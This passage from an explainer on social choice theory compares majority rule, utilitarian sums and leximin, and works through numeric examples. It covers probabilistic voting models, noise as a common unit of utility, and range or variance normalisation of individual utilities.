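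The result depends heavily on the invariance axiom. d'Aspremont and Gevers replace it with an axiom under which levels of utility, but not gains, can be compared. They also assume that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result, and they exclude a rule that always favours the best off. The only rule left is leximin, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by looking at the next worst off. If x gives two people 1 and 9, and y gives them 3 and 4, the sum favours x and leximin favours y. Now add 5 to the first person's utilities, so that x gives 6 and 9 and y gives 8 and 4. The sum still favours x, but leximin now favours x too, because the lowest utility is 6 under x and 4 under y.

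A planner who can't compare levels can't tell who is worst off, so a rule for such a planner can't give that person priority. As d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge, the invariance axiom therefore already contains the sum's insensitivity to how utility is distributed. They also think that once a planner can compare people at all, it is natural to assume that both levels and gains are comparable. The axioms then no longer single out the sum. The theorem is a strong argument for adding utilities only if we have some reason to think we can compare gains but not levels.

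Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each person's doesn't change how the options rank by total utility, because every option's total is multiplied by that number and shifted by the same amount. Multiplying each person's utilities by a different positive number can change the ranking. If two people disagree about a pair of options, a large enough multiplier for either person gives the option that person prefers the higher total.

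### From the median to the mean

The people with ideal points at 0, 1 and 5 can show how much the scale matters. Majority rule chooses the median, 1. Suppose instead that the group maximises total utility, and that each person's utility for a policy x is minus the square of the distance from her ideal point. The total loss is

x² + (x − 1)² + (x − 5)² = 14 + 3(x − 2)²

This is smallest at x = 2, the mean of the ideal points. The mean minimizes the total squared distance for any number of people, because that total equals a constant plus the number of people times the squared distance from x to the mean.

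Multiplying the utilities of the person at 5 by a factor k changes the best policy to a weighted mean, (0 + 1 + 5k)/(2 + k). This mean is 2.75 when k = 2 and approaches 5 as k grows.

If each person's utility is instead minus the distance itself, the total loss is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 at 1 and 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 at 2. The sum of utilities now peaks at the median. Each person still ranks the policies in the same order, because squaring two distances doesn't change which is larger.

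| Factor for the person at 5 | Sum with squared distance | Sum with plain distance | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.75 | Anything from 1 to 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5 | 1 |

Even a small change in k moves the best policy with squared distance, but with plain distance the best policy stays the same until k reaches 2 and jumps to 5 above that.

Harsanyi's method could help us choose between the two columns. We could offer the person at 5 a choice between a policy of 3 for certain and a coin toss between 1 and 5. With plain distance, she is indifferent, because her average distance is 2 either way. With squared distance, she prefers 3, because her loss is 4 for certain and 8 on average with the toss. But we can't learn k from such choices, because doubling all her utilities doesn't change her preferences between gambles.

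### When the majority and the sum agree

In many cases the group can avoid the problem, because counting votes and adding utilities give the same answer. A majority prefers A to B when the median utility difference is positive, and A has the higher total when the mean difference is positive. For the three voters with differences of +1, +1 and −1.5, the median is +1 and the mean is about +0.17, so A wins under both methods. Doubling the third voter's numbers leaves the median at +1 but lowers the mean to about −0.33, so A still wins by counting but B wins by adding.

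Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, calls a profile "reasonable" if the mean and median utility differences have the same sign for every pair of options. In a reasonable profile, majorities rank the options in order of total utility, so cycles can't occur and the option with the highest total is the Condorcet winner. The condition holds for any pair whose mean difference is larger than the standard deviation of the differences, because the mean and median differ by at most one standard deviation. This test is stricter than necessary. The three voters fail it, with a standard deviation of about 1.18, even though majority and sum agree before the doubling.

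Pivato also shows that large populations are very likely to be reasonable if voters' utilities are drawn independently from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution in which the options have different means. With seven options and 10,000 voters, his bound implies that the profile is reasonable with a probability of at least 97.5% if, for each pair of options, the chance that a voter disagrees with the mean is at most 40% and the standard deviation of the utility differences is at most about three times the size of their mean. Similar results hold when voters have ideal points in several dimensions, for example if the ideal points follow a normal distribution and utility falls with squared distance.

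These results depend more on the shape of the distribution than on the number of voters. If most people mildly prefer A and a minority desperately wants B, the mean and median difference in utility between A and B can have opposite signs, and a larger sample makes this disagreement more certain. The assumption that voters' utilities are independent is also doubtful, because people in the same community tend to want similar things. Pivato cites evidence against it, but notes that his results still hold if the correlations are weak enough.

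Rescaling each person's utilities separately doesn't necessarily make majority rule and the sum of utilities disagree. If each voter's utilities were multiplied by a random positive factor unrelated to her preferences, the expected difference between A and B would be multiplied by the average factor and keep its sign. In a large population, the majority and the sum would still agree. They can disagree when the factors are correlated with preferences, for example if only B's supporters have their utilities doubled.

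Pivato suggests that a society could survey a representative sample to estimate people's utilities, for instance by asking how much they would pay for each option. If the estimated utilities looked reasonable, the society could then decide by majority votes. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as on how much people care, so anyone using this survey would also have to justify treating money as a common unit.

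### When voting has a cost

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, a preliminary draft, argue that majority votes can reflect how strongly people care, without a survey, because voting takes time and effort and people can stay at home. In their model, someone votes only if the burden of voting is smaller than her stake in the result multiplied by the chance that her vote will decide it. If that chance is 1 in 100, a person with a stake of 1 votes when her burden is below 0.01, and a person with a stake of 0.1 votes when it is below 0.001. If burdens are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people with the higher stake are ten times as likely to vote.

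Suppose 90% of the electorate prefers A with a stake of 0.1 each, and 10% prefers B with a stake of 1. With compulsory voting, A wins easily. But averaged over the whole electorate, the stakes are 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, so B has the higher total. In the model, B's supporters also cast more votes on average. If they cast fewer, B would be behind, and a vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be decisive. B's supporters would then have both the higher total stake and the better chance of changing the result, so they would cast more votes than A's supporters, which contradicts the assumption that they cast fewer.

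In large elections the result no longer depends on voting costs being evenly spread. A single vote is so unlikely to matter that only people with costs close to zero vote, and almost any smooth distribution is roughly even within such a narrow range. As the electorate grows, the probability that the side with the higher total stake wins approaches one. The result doesn't hold for other voting thresholds. If A needs twice as many votes as B, A wins only when its supporters' total stake is more than four times as large, because the rule also makes each B supporter's vote more likely to be decisive, which gives them a stronger reason to turn out.

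The cost of voting is the common unit here. Doubling the numbers that represent both a voter's stake and her cost doesn't change her behavior. If she actually cares twice as much and her cost stays the same, she is more likely to vote. Krishna and Morgan assume that costs are independent of which side people are on and how much they care. Suppose instead that A's supporters live further from the polling stations, so that their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Half as many of them would vote at any given stake, and their interests would get half the weight in the election.

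The model also implies that the share of people who vote shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, but more than half of those eligible often vote in national elections. Many of them must have some other reason to vote, such as a sense of duty, which need not be strongest among those with the most at stake.

### The mean voter and the 64% rule

The median voter theorem doesn't extend to votes on several issues at once, where there is usually no Condorcet winner. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite option. The mean voter is an imaginary person whose utility parameters are the average of everyone's.

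One condition on preferences is that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of a policy's features, with her own weight for each feature. Voters who prefer x to y and those who prefer y to x then lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the space of weights. This covers squared distance, with voters' ideal points in place of the weights, so the mean voter's favourite policy maximises the sum of utilities in that case too.

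The other condition, on how voters are distributed, holds if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution or an even spread over a region without dents or holes. Any flat boundary through the mean then has at least 1/e of the voters, about 37%, on each side. The mean voter is on the side that prefers her own favourite, so at least about 37% of voters support it and at most about 63% oppose it. Caplin and Nalebuff's proof uses a theorem of András Prékopa and Christer Borell to reduce the problem to a single dimension.

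For example, suppose ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle. A line through the mean, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the voters. The other 5/9, or 56%, would vote for a small move towards that side, which is enough to defeat the mean under simple majority rule but not under the 64% rule. The three people at 0, 1 and 5 are too few and too scattered to meet the condition. The people at 0 and 1 both prefer 1.9 to the mean of 2, so two-thirds of the group votes against the mean.

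The threshold can be much higher without some limit on how voters are distributed. Crès and Ünver (2005) note that in the worst case a group voting on n issues needs a majority of 1 − 1/n before any policy is safe, which is 90% for ten issues. But they also find that if all the candidates' platforms lie along a few ideological dimensions, and the links between these dimensions and the issues are random, the mean voter's position almost surely becomes safe even under simple majority rule as the number of issues grows.

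Who the mean voter is depends on how people's weights are scaled. Suppose three voters are dividing a budget between roads and schools. If a share r goes to roads, a voter with weight a on roads and b on schools has utility a ln(r) + b ln(1 − r), and her favourite share for roads is a/(a + b). Let the three favourites be 25%, 50% and 75%. Multiplying both of a voter's weights by the same positive number doesn't change her ranking of budgets, so many pairs of weights represent the same preferences.

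| How the weights are scaled | Voters' weights (roads, schools) | Mean weights | Mean voter's favourite share for roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |
| Weight on schools is 1 | (0.33, 1), (1, 1), (3, 1) | (1.44, 1) | 59% |
| Weight on roads is 1 | (1, 3), (1, 1), (1, 0.33) | (1, 1.44) | 41% |

In each row, the mean voter's favourite is also the budget with the highest total utility on that scale.

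The choice of scale can also determine whether the 64% guarantee applies. In one example, a large electorate's favourite shares for roads are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. If each voter's weights add up to 1, the mean voter wants the median share, 50%, and that share can't lose even a simple majority vote. If everyone's weight on schools is 1, the weights on roads run from about 0.05 to 19, and the strongest supporters of roads pull the mean voter's favourite up to 69%. About 72% of the electorate would vote for a slightly smaller share. The distribution of weights no longer meets Caplin and Nalebuff's condition, although nobody's ranking of budgets has changed.

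Setting everyone's weight on schools to 1 treats the same improvement in schools as equally valuable to every voter, including those without children. Setting everyone's weight on money to 1 instead would treat an extra pound as equally valuable to rich and poor voters.

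## The view that the randomness of choices can set the scale

Like money, the randomness in people's choices could serve as a common unit for measuring preferences. Someone who picks an option 95 times out of 100 prefers it more strongly, relative to the random variation in her own judgments, than someone who picks it 60 times out of 100. If that variation were the same size for everyone, an observer could use how reliably people choose to compare how much they care.

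### Noise as a unit

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks A over B with probability p has a utility difference of s × ln(p/(1 − p)), where s is her noise scale. Suppose the first two voters pick A 73% of the time and the third picks it 18% of the time. Setting s to 1 for everybody gives differences of about +1, +1 and −1.5, the same numbers as before. They total 0.5 in favour of A, and the observer gets this total without asking anybody how strongly she feels.

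If we measure utilities in noise units, we can distinguish the clerk's conversion from the threat to the third voter's job, which we could not do from the utility numbers alone. The conversion leaves her choices and the total unchanged, while the threat makes her pick B more often and gives B the higher total.

But reading more closely would change her choices in the same way as the threat to her job, so adding up these numbers makes sense only if everyone's noise corresponds to the same amount of utility.

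### Two candidates and a noisy electorate

In some models of elections, noise determines each voter's weight, whether or not it should. Suppose two candidates, A and B, announce policies x_A and x_B, each trying to maximise their expected votes. Voter i gets utility uᵢ(x) from policy x. She also has a bias βᵢ towards B for reasons unrelated to the policies, such as B's personality, and a negative bias favours A. She votes for A if uᵢ(x_A) ≥ uᵢ(x_B) + βᵢ. The candidates know her utility function but not her bias, which they treat as a random number with distribution Fᵢ and density fᵢ.

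An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither candidate can gain votes by moving alone. The candidates' calculations determine the location of any equilibrium away from the edge of the available policies.

1. Voter i votes for A with probability Fᵢ(tᵢ), where tᵢ = uᵢ(x_A) − uᵢ(x_B). A wants the sum of these probabilities to be as large as possible, and B wants it to be as small as possible.
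2. At A's best policy, a small move in any direction leaves the sum unchanged to a first approximation. This means that Σ fᵢ(tᵢ)∇uᵢ(x_A) = 0. The gradient ∇uᵢ shows how fast the voter's utility rises in each direction, and on a single issue it is just a slope.
3. B's condition is Σ fᵢ(tᵢ)∇uᵢ(x_B) = 0, with the same weights.
4. Both policies therefore maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. If every voter's utility function is strictly concave, so that it curves downwards everywhere, the sum has only one peak, and x_A = x_B.
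5. When the policies are the same, every tᵢ is zero. What remains is Σ fᵢ(0)∇uᵢ(x) = 0.

The candidates therefore both choose the policy that maximises Σ fᵢ(0)uᵢ(x). The weight fᵢ(0) reflects how likely the voter is to be almost undecided when the candidates offer the same policy, since those are the votes that a small change of policy can win. If the weights are equal, the candidates maximise the utilitarian sum. With squared-distance utility and ideal points θᵢ, the condition becomes

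x = Σ fᵢ(0)θᵢ / Σ fᵢ(0)

This is the mean of the ideal points when the densities are equal. The result goes back to Hinich (1977), *Equilibrium in spatial voting: The median voter result is an artifact*. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, extended it to parties that compete by promising money to different groups. Unlike Caplin and Nalebuff's mean-voter result, the result doesn't require a 64% majority, because it comes from the randomness in voters' choices.

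This can overturn a majority, as it does for the people with ideal points at 0, 1 and 5. Suppose policies run from 0 to 5 and each person's bias is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50. Each person then votes for A with probability 1/2 + tᵢ/100. If A proposes the median, 1, and B proposes the mean, 2, the probabilities of voting for A are 53%, 51% and 43%, so A can expect 1.47 votes and B 1.53. A would win by two votes to one without the biases, but the person at 5 prefers B's policy so strongly that her probability of voting for A is 7 percentage points below one half, while the other two are above it by only 4 points in total.

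### Stretching utility and stretching noise

Each person's influence on the outcome depends on the density of her bias at zero times the slope of her utility. The table shows what happens if only the person at 5 changes.

| Change for the person at 5 | Slope of utility | Density at zero | Her weight | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility and noise both double | × 2 | × 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
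| Noise doubles | × 1 | × 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Utility doubles | × 2 | × 1 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Noise halves | × 1 | × 2 | 2 | 2.75 |

When her noise doubles, her bias ranges from −100 to 100 instead of −50 to 50. The same probability covers twice the range, so the density falls by half. The equilibrium is then (0 + 1 + 0.5 × 5)/2.5 = 1.4. If her utility doubles as well, the steeper slope makes up for the lower density. Doubling both is a relabelling that leaves her votes and the outcome unchanged.

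The last two rows have the same equilibrium because the person at 5 votes the same way in both. Lindbeck and Weibull note that when the noise distribution is fixed, adding a constant is the only change to a voter's utilities that leaves her votes unchanged. If the distribution can change too, only the voting probabilities matter, so a candidate who knows them has no reason to ask whether a voter cares twice as much or is half as noisy.

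### Products instead of sums

The additive model assumes that bias adds to utility, but it could also multiply it. Coughlin and Nitzan studied a model of this kind in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, published in 1981. All utilities are positive, and a voter picks A with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

In the more general version that Duggan presents, she votes for A if uᵢ(x_A) ≥ uᵢ(x_B) × βᵢ, so a bias of 1 is neutral. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

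ln uᵢ(x_A) ≥ ln uᵢ(x_B) + ln βᵢ

This is the additive model again, with ln u as the utility and ln β as the bias. A neutral bias, β = 1, becomes ln 1 = 0. If everybody's bias has the same density at the neutral point, the candidates choose the policy with the highest sum of ln uᵢ. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so this policy also has the highest product of utilities. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the same product for other reasons.

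Suppose policy x gives two voters utilities of 9 and 1, and policy y gives them 4 each. The sum favours x by 10 to 8, but the product favours y by 16 to 9. If one candidate proposes x and a rival proposes y, the first voter supports x with probability 9/13 and the second with probability 1/5. The candidate proposing x therefore gets 0.89 expected votes and the rival gets 1.11.

Multiplying both of the first voter's utilities by 10 changes nothing, because her choices depend only on their ratio. But squaring them gives 81 for x and 16 for y, so the product now favours x by 81 to 64, and x's expected share is slightly more than one of the two votes. Squaring a utility doubles its logarithm, so it doubles the first voter's weight in the additive version.

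Coughlin and Nitzan's formula is also the Bradley–Terry formula with s = 1 and ln u in place of u. The same votes and equilibrium are therefore consistent with candidates maximising a product of utilities, if the utilities are u, or a sum, if they are ln u. Voting records can't show which of these is the voters' real utility, so any argument for adding u rather than ln u, or the reverse, needs a reason from outside the election.

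### When there is little noise

The derivation shows where an equilibrium must be if one exists, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Suppose the biases of the people at 0, 1 and 5 run only from −4 to 4, and both candidates propose the mean, 2. Each expects 1.5 votes. If A moves to 0.5, the person at 0 votes for A with probability 97%, the person at 1 with probability 59%, and the person at 5 never does. A's expected vote rises to 1.56. The person at 5 strongly dislikes the move, but once she is certain to vote against A, any further dislike doesn't reduce A's expected vote.

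The median is not stable either. If both candidates propose 1, a candidate who moves to 1.1 gains about 0.07 of a vote, because the person at 5 is close enough to undecided for her stronger preference to count again. With evenly spread biases, the mean is an equilibrium in this example only if the biases extend at least 4.5 in each direction. If they extend less than that, no pair of fixed policies is an equilibrium.

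Laussel and Le Breton (2002), in *Unidimensional Downsian politics*, show that this problem is general when candidates who want votes compete on a single issue. Arbitrarily small noise eliminates every equilibrium in which each candidate settles on one policy (a pure-strategy equilibrium). They conclude that empirical work should pay more attention to the strength of party loyalties in each group of voters, because the predictions are very sensitive to it.

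Candidates can still use mixed strategies, choosing a policy at random so that the rival can't predict it. Duggan reports that mixed-strategy equilibria always exist in the additive model. As the noise shrinks to zero, the policies chosen in these equilibria get closer and closer to the median. Banks and Duggan (2005), in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, take this as an answer to Hinich, because it means that the median isn't an artifact of leaving out a little noise. As noise increases, the outcome moves gradually away from the median, even though the single stable policy disappears along the way.

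This limits the use of noise as a unit. Candidates respond to the intensity of preferences when there is plenty of noise, because a stronger preference then always shifts the probability of a vote a little further. When there is little noise, most votes are nearly certain, so candidates just count the voters on each side.

Large electorates may supply the missing noise. In *A theory of voting in large elections* (2006), McKelvey and Patty assume that voters consider the chance that their vote will matter but choose with some randomness, so they don't always pick the better option. With enough voters, all the candidates converge on the policy that maximises the expected sum of utilities, even if people can abstain. Patty (1999) explains why in *Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters*. As the electorate grows, a single vote is less likely to decide the election, so voters become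 almost indifferent about how they cast it. Their stakes become so small relative to the noise that no change of policy can make anyone certain to vote a particular way.

### Noise about what people want

So far the noise has concerned how voters feel about the candidates, but candidates can also be unsure which policies voters want. Duggan models voters whose ideal points are random and who vote for the policy they prefer, without any bias towards a candidate. On a single issue, the equilibrium is then the median of the distribution obtained by averaging all the voters' ideal-point distributions with equal weight.

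Suppose the candidates know only that the three ideal points lie within 0.5 of 0, 1 and 5 respectively. A third of the combined distribution lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a third between 0.5 and 1.5, and a third between 4.5 and 5.5, so the median is 1. Doubling the uncertainty about the third person spreads her third over the range between 4 and 6, but the median remains 1. Stretching her utilities has no effect either, because she votes for the same policy as before.

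Thus the same amount of uncertainty can lead to the mean or the median, depending on what the candidates are uncertain about. An observer who wants to use noise as a unit has to know both how often people's choices vary and that the variation comes from something people weigh against the stakes, such as a liking for one candidate, rather than from doubt about which option a person likes best.

### Votes or victory

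Candidates may care about winning rather than about their share of the vote. Patty shows that this often makes no difference. If every voter is equally likely to support each candidate, a policy that is best among nearby policies for one aim is also best among them for the other, with any number of candidates. The proof assumes that voters' random preferences are independent.

Duggan gives an example with three voters in which the mean-voter logic fails. By moving slightly, one candidate loses twice as much support from the first voter as she gains from each of the other two. Her expected vote stays almost the same, but her chance of winning rises because two voters make a majority. The example depends on utility functions that are unusually close to linear near the equilibrium. Duggan finds that small moves no longer raise a candidate's chance of winning if at least one voter's utility curves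 downwards there in every direction and the biases are evenly spread.

When one party is more popular than the other, the two aims usually lead to different policies. Lindbeck and Weibull find that parties that want to win then give extra weight to supporters of the more popular party. A vote decides the election only if all the other votes tie. Leaving out one of the popular party's supporters makes the remaining voters more evenly split, so her vote is more likely to decide the election.

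### Loyal voters and swing voters

Even when parties care only about votes, a voter's weight depends on her loyalties as well as on the randomness of her choice. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, voters get utility from their income and from everything else about a party. Each voter knows which party she prefers and always votes for it. The randomness comes from the parties' uncertainty about these preferences, since they can predict how people feel about money better than how they feel about politicians.

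If the parties are equally uncertain about everyone's loyalties, competition for votes gives the same distribution of income as a government that maximises total utility, even though the parties care only about votes. In that distribution, an extra pound brings the same average gain in every group. This result is the strongest argument that noise leads to a fair weighting.

The result changes when loyalties differ between groups. Suppose that a poor, a middle-income and a rich group are the same size, average income is 100, and everyone's utility is the logarithm of income. If both parties promised the same, 88% of the poor would vote for one party and 88% of the rich for the other, while the middle group would split evenly. If the parties' uncertainty about each voter follows the logistic distribution with a noise scale of 1, the density at zero is 0.25 for the middle group and about 0.105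 for the other two. Income in equilibrium is proportional to these densities, so the middle group ends up with about 163 and the other two with about 68 each, whatever they earned originally.

An extra pound is worth just as much to a loyal voter as to a swing voter with the same income. The loyal voter gets less because her vote is harder to change. Lindbeck and Weibull connect this to "Director's law", the economist Aaron Director's idea that governments spend mainly on the middle classes and tax the poor and the rich to pay for it.

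The favoured group can change if people can abstain. Suppose each person votes only when the difference between the parties is worth more than 2 to her. The parties now compete for people on the verge of voting, so the relevant densities are those at −2 and +2. These add up to 0.21 for the middle group and 0.27 for each of the other two. In any equilibrium, the middle group now gets about 85 and the others about 108, although neither anyone's need for money nor the spread of the noise has changed.

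Duggan says that equal densities let us compare voters' utilities, but that there is "no special moral basis" for comparing them this way. An observer who doesn't know how people's noise differs might still treat it as equal, much as the Borda count treats unknown gaps between ranks as equal. This is harder to defend once the observer knows why someone's choices are noisy. A person may choose inconsistently because little is at stake for her, but also because she is tired, in a hurry or reading in her second language. In these last three cases, measuring her utility in units of her noise makes her interests look smaller than they are.

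The observer can check some of these explanations. If a person chooses more consistently after a night's sleep, and nothing about the options has changed, her noise has probably fallen. The observer could then correct her tired choices to match her rested ones, but still wouldn't know how much noise she has when rested compared with anybody else.

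## The view that each person's scale should be removed

If nobody can compare one person's unit of utility with another's, a group can discard the units and still use more information than rankings, because the ratios between a person's utility differences don't depend on her unit. The group can use these ratios by giving everyone's utilities the same range or spread before adding them, or by multiplying people's gains over a fallback point.

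### Setting every range from 0 to 1

Normalisation means setting each person's utilities to a common range or spread before combining them. The simplest version gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1:

Nᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest utilities. If an analyst replaces Uᵢ with aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, the constant bᵢ cancels within each bracket and the factor aᵢ cancels between top and bottom, so Nᵢ stays the same. Adding up the normalised utilities gives a rule called relative utilitarianism.

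When the utilities come from gambles, as in the fruit example, the common unit is a chance of getting one's favourite option. Under the rule, shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Ann's worst option to her favourite counts as much as doing the same for Bob.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that only this rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms applied to preferences over gambles. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, start instead from Harsanyi's theorem, which doesn't determine the weights in the sum, and add one axiom about conflicts between two people. If Ann prefers gamble p, Bob prefers gamble q, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires the group to be indifferent whenever Ann's and Bob's preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale. It follows quickly from this axiom that the weights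 must be equal.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks gambles by w₁N₁ + … + wₙNₙ, with positive weights.
2. Suppose Ann prefers p to q by 0.2, Bob prefers q to p by 0.2, and nobody else minds.
3. The new axiom says that p and q tie, so 0.2w_Ann − 0.2w_Bob = 0 and the two weights are equal.
4. The same argument works for every pair of people.

Karni and Weymark's proof relies on the assumption that, for each person, there are two gambles between which only she has a preference. Mixtures of these gambles provide the conflicts in step 2.

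The result depends mostly on a decision made before the proof starts, which is to measure strength of preference on the 0–1 scale. Karni and Weymark call this decision a normative judgement, since it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't. They cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that such a postulate rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

### An option that changes the result without winning

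Suppose two voters have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and a third has 0 for A and 1 for B. Each voter's utilities already range from 0 to 1, so A wins 2 to 1. Then somebody proposes C, which is worth −2 to the first two voters and 0.5 to the third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first two voters, original utilities | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Third voter, original utilities | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
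| Each of the first two voters, normalised | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Third voter, normalised | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalised total | 2 | 2.33 | 0.5 |

B now wins, although C comes last and nobody's feelings about A and B have changed. Adding C widened the first two voters' ranges from 1 to 3, so rescaling shrinks their preference for A over B to a third of its former size. The third voter's range is still 1, so her preference for B keeps its full weight.

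Arrow objected to relative utilitarianism on these grounds, using an added option that everyone considers worst. The example also works when everyone considers C worst. If C is worth −0.1 to the third voter, the totals are 2.09 for A and 2.33 for B.

In Arrow's terms, the rule gives up independence, because C affects how the group ranks A and B. It keeps Pareto, non-dictatorship and, for any finite list of options, an unrestricted domain. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of independence that makes the group ignore changes in intensity. Their abstract opens with a quotation in defense of this. If comparisons between people have to rest on preferences alone, we can tell that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's only from how both people compare those options with other options.

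On this view C is relevant because it shows that the first two voters have much bigger worries than the choice between A and B. But their preference between A and B is weak compared with the third voter's only if the distance from worst to best matters equally to all three. If the original numbers were already comparable, each voter still gains or loses 1.

The third voter also has a reason to propose C even if C has no chance of winning. The other two can defend themselves by pretending that C is no worse than B. Their reports for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0, and A wins again by 2 to 1. Normalisation stops voters from stretching their whole scale, which is why Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, calls it a partial solution to exaggeration. But voters can still move an option up or down within the scale. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, every normalisation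 that satisfies Pareto without creating a dictator is open to lying and to the effects of irrelevant options, not just the 0–1 range.

### Which options belong on the list

d’Aspremont and Gevers think Arrow's objection loses much of its force if the list already includes the worst outcome that each person can imagine. No later proposal could then lengthen anybody's range at the bottom. This suggests normalising once, over a long list of options, instead of starting again for each decision.

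Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use Sen's terms "broad" for methods that normalise once and "narrow" for methods that normalise again for each set of options. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to put the theories' verdicts on a common scale, but they intend their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too.

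Narrow methods become majority voting when there are only two options. Each person's better option gets one fixed score and their worse option gets another, so everyone's gap is the same size. Mr Smith's loss of 20 from an evening of bridge then counts for no more than each friend's gain of 1. Narrow methods can also produce the same cycles as majority voting. Suppose four people rank three options C, B, A, three people rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4. If each person's middle option is halfway between the other two, normalising once over all three options, from 0 to 1, gives totals of 4.5 for A, 5 for B and 5.5 for C. The cycle disappears if the group uses these totals to compare every pair.

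A broad method also lets some decisions matter more to a person than others, which helps distinguish relabelling from a change of intensity. Suppose each of the original three voters has a range of 10 over a long list of options. Their differences of +1, +1 and −1.5 between A and B become +0.1, +0.1 and −0.15, and A wins. If a clerk doubles all the third voter's numbers, her range also doubles, so her difference stays at −0.15. If she instead learns that she would lose her job under A, and A is still not the worst thing on her list, only her utility for A falls. Her difference becomes, say, −0.3, and B wins. The result therefore changes with her stake in the decision but not with the clerk's relabelling, as one would hope. However, it also wouldn't change if she came to care twice as much about everything.

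These advantages come with drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose averaging each person's spread over all the sets of options that might come up, weighted by how likely each set seemed before any evidence came in. They admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls in such a distribution, and offer the method as an account of the right answer rather than a procedure to follow. Whoever writes the list also has a lot of power over the result. A group that put C on its list from the beginning would choose B over A whether or not C was available. That group would at least be consistent, but another group of identical people whose list contained only A and B would choose A.

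### Equal influence

Even with an agreed list of options, the range may be a poor measure of how much influence a person has. Suppose there are 100 options. One voter scores 50 of them 1 and the other 50 0. Another scores one option 1, one option 0, and the other 98 0.5. Both voters have the same range, but the first voter's scores differ by 1 in about half of all possible pairs, while the second voter has a preference in only about 4% of pairs. The first voter will have far more influence on the group's decisions.

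Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the same complaint using the example of Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. The scale of her utilitarian theory runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The other theory classes almost every action as either permitted or forbidden. Setting the two ranges equal makes one lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

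They prefer to equalise the variance, using

Zᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ is the person's mean utility over the options and σᵢ is the standard deviation. Statisticians call these z-scores. In the example with 100 options, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so this method makes the second voter's few preferences about seven times as large, relative to the first voter's, as they were on the 0–1 scale.

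Sen doubted that any normalisation is fairer than the rest. One could just as well give the worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that this method treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose there are ten options and two people who are each indifferent between nine of them. The gap between the best and worst options is 1 for a person who loves the tenth, but only 1/9 for a person who hates it. Range and variance normalisation both give these two people gaps of the same size.

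Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two ways of making "equal say" precise, to help choose between equalizing ranges and equalizing variances. One treats a person's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point. If the person is indifferent between all the options, the point lies on the line where every coordinate is equal, and the person has no influence on the sum. The further the point is from that line, the more say the person has. Straight-line distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. But if distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the argument supports equal ranges instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that the straight-line measure isn't obviously the right one.

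Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. They consider giving a person slightly more weight without knowing how the other people's utilities will add up.

1. The chance that her extra weight reverses the group's ranking of two options is proportional to the gap d between her utilities for them.
2. If it does, she gets an option that is better for her by d.
3. Her expected benefit from that pair is therefore proportional to d².
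4. The average of d² over all pairs of options is proportional to her variance, so equal variances give everyone the same expected benefit.

If we counted only a person's chance of being decisive, and not what they gain by it, the argument would stop at step 1. The group would then equalise the average gap rather than the variance.

Under variance normalisation, adding C still changes the choice between A and B. When A and B are the only options, each voter's gap between them is 2 standard deviations and A wins. Adding C reduces the gap to 0.80 for each of the first two voters and increases it to 2.45 for the third, so B wins comfortably.

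Another question is why influence should be equal at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. That makes the argument for equal influence stronger for voters than for Sophie's theories. Even so, a person in constant pain may have more at stake in most decisions than her healthy neighbours. Equal influence would then give her too little weight, although it would protect her neighbours if she were exaggerating.

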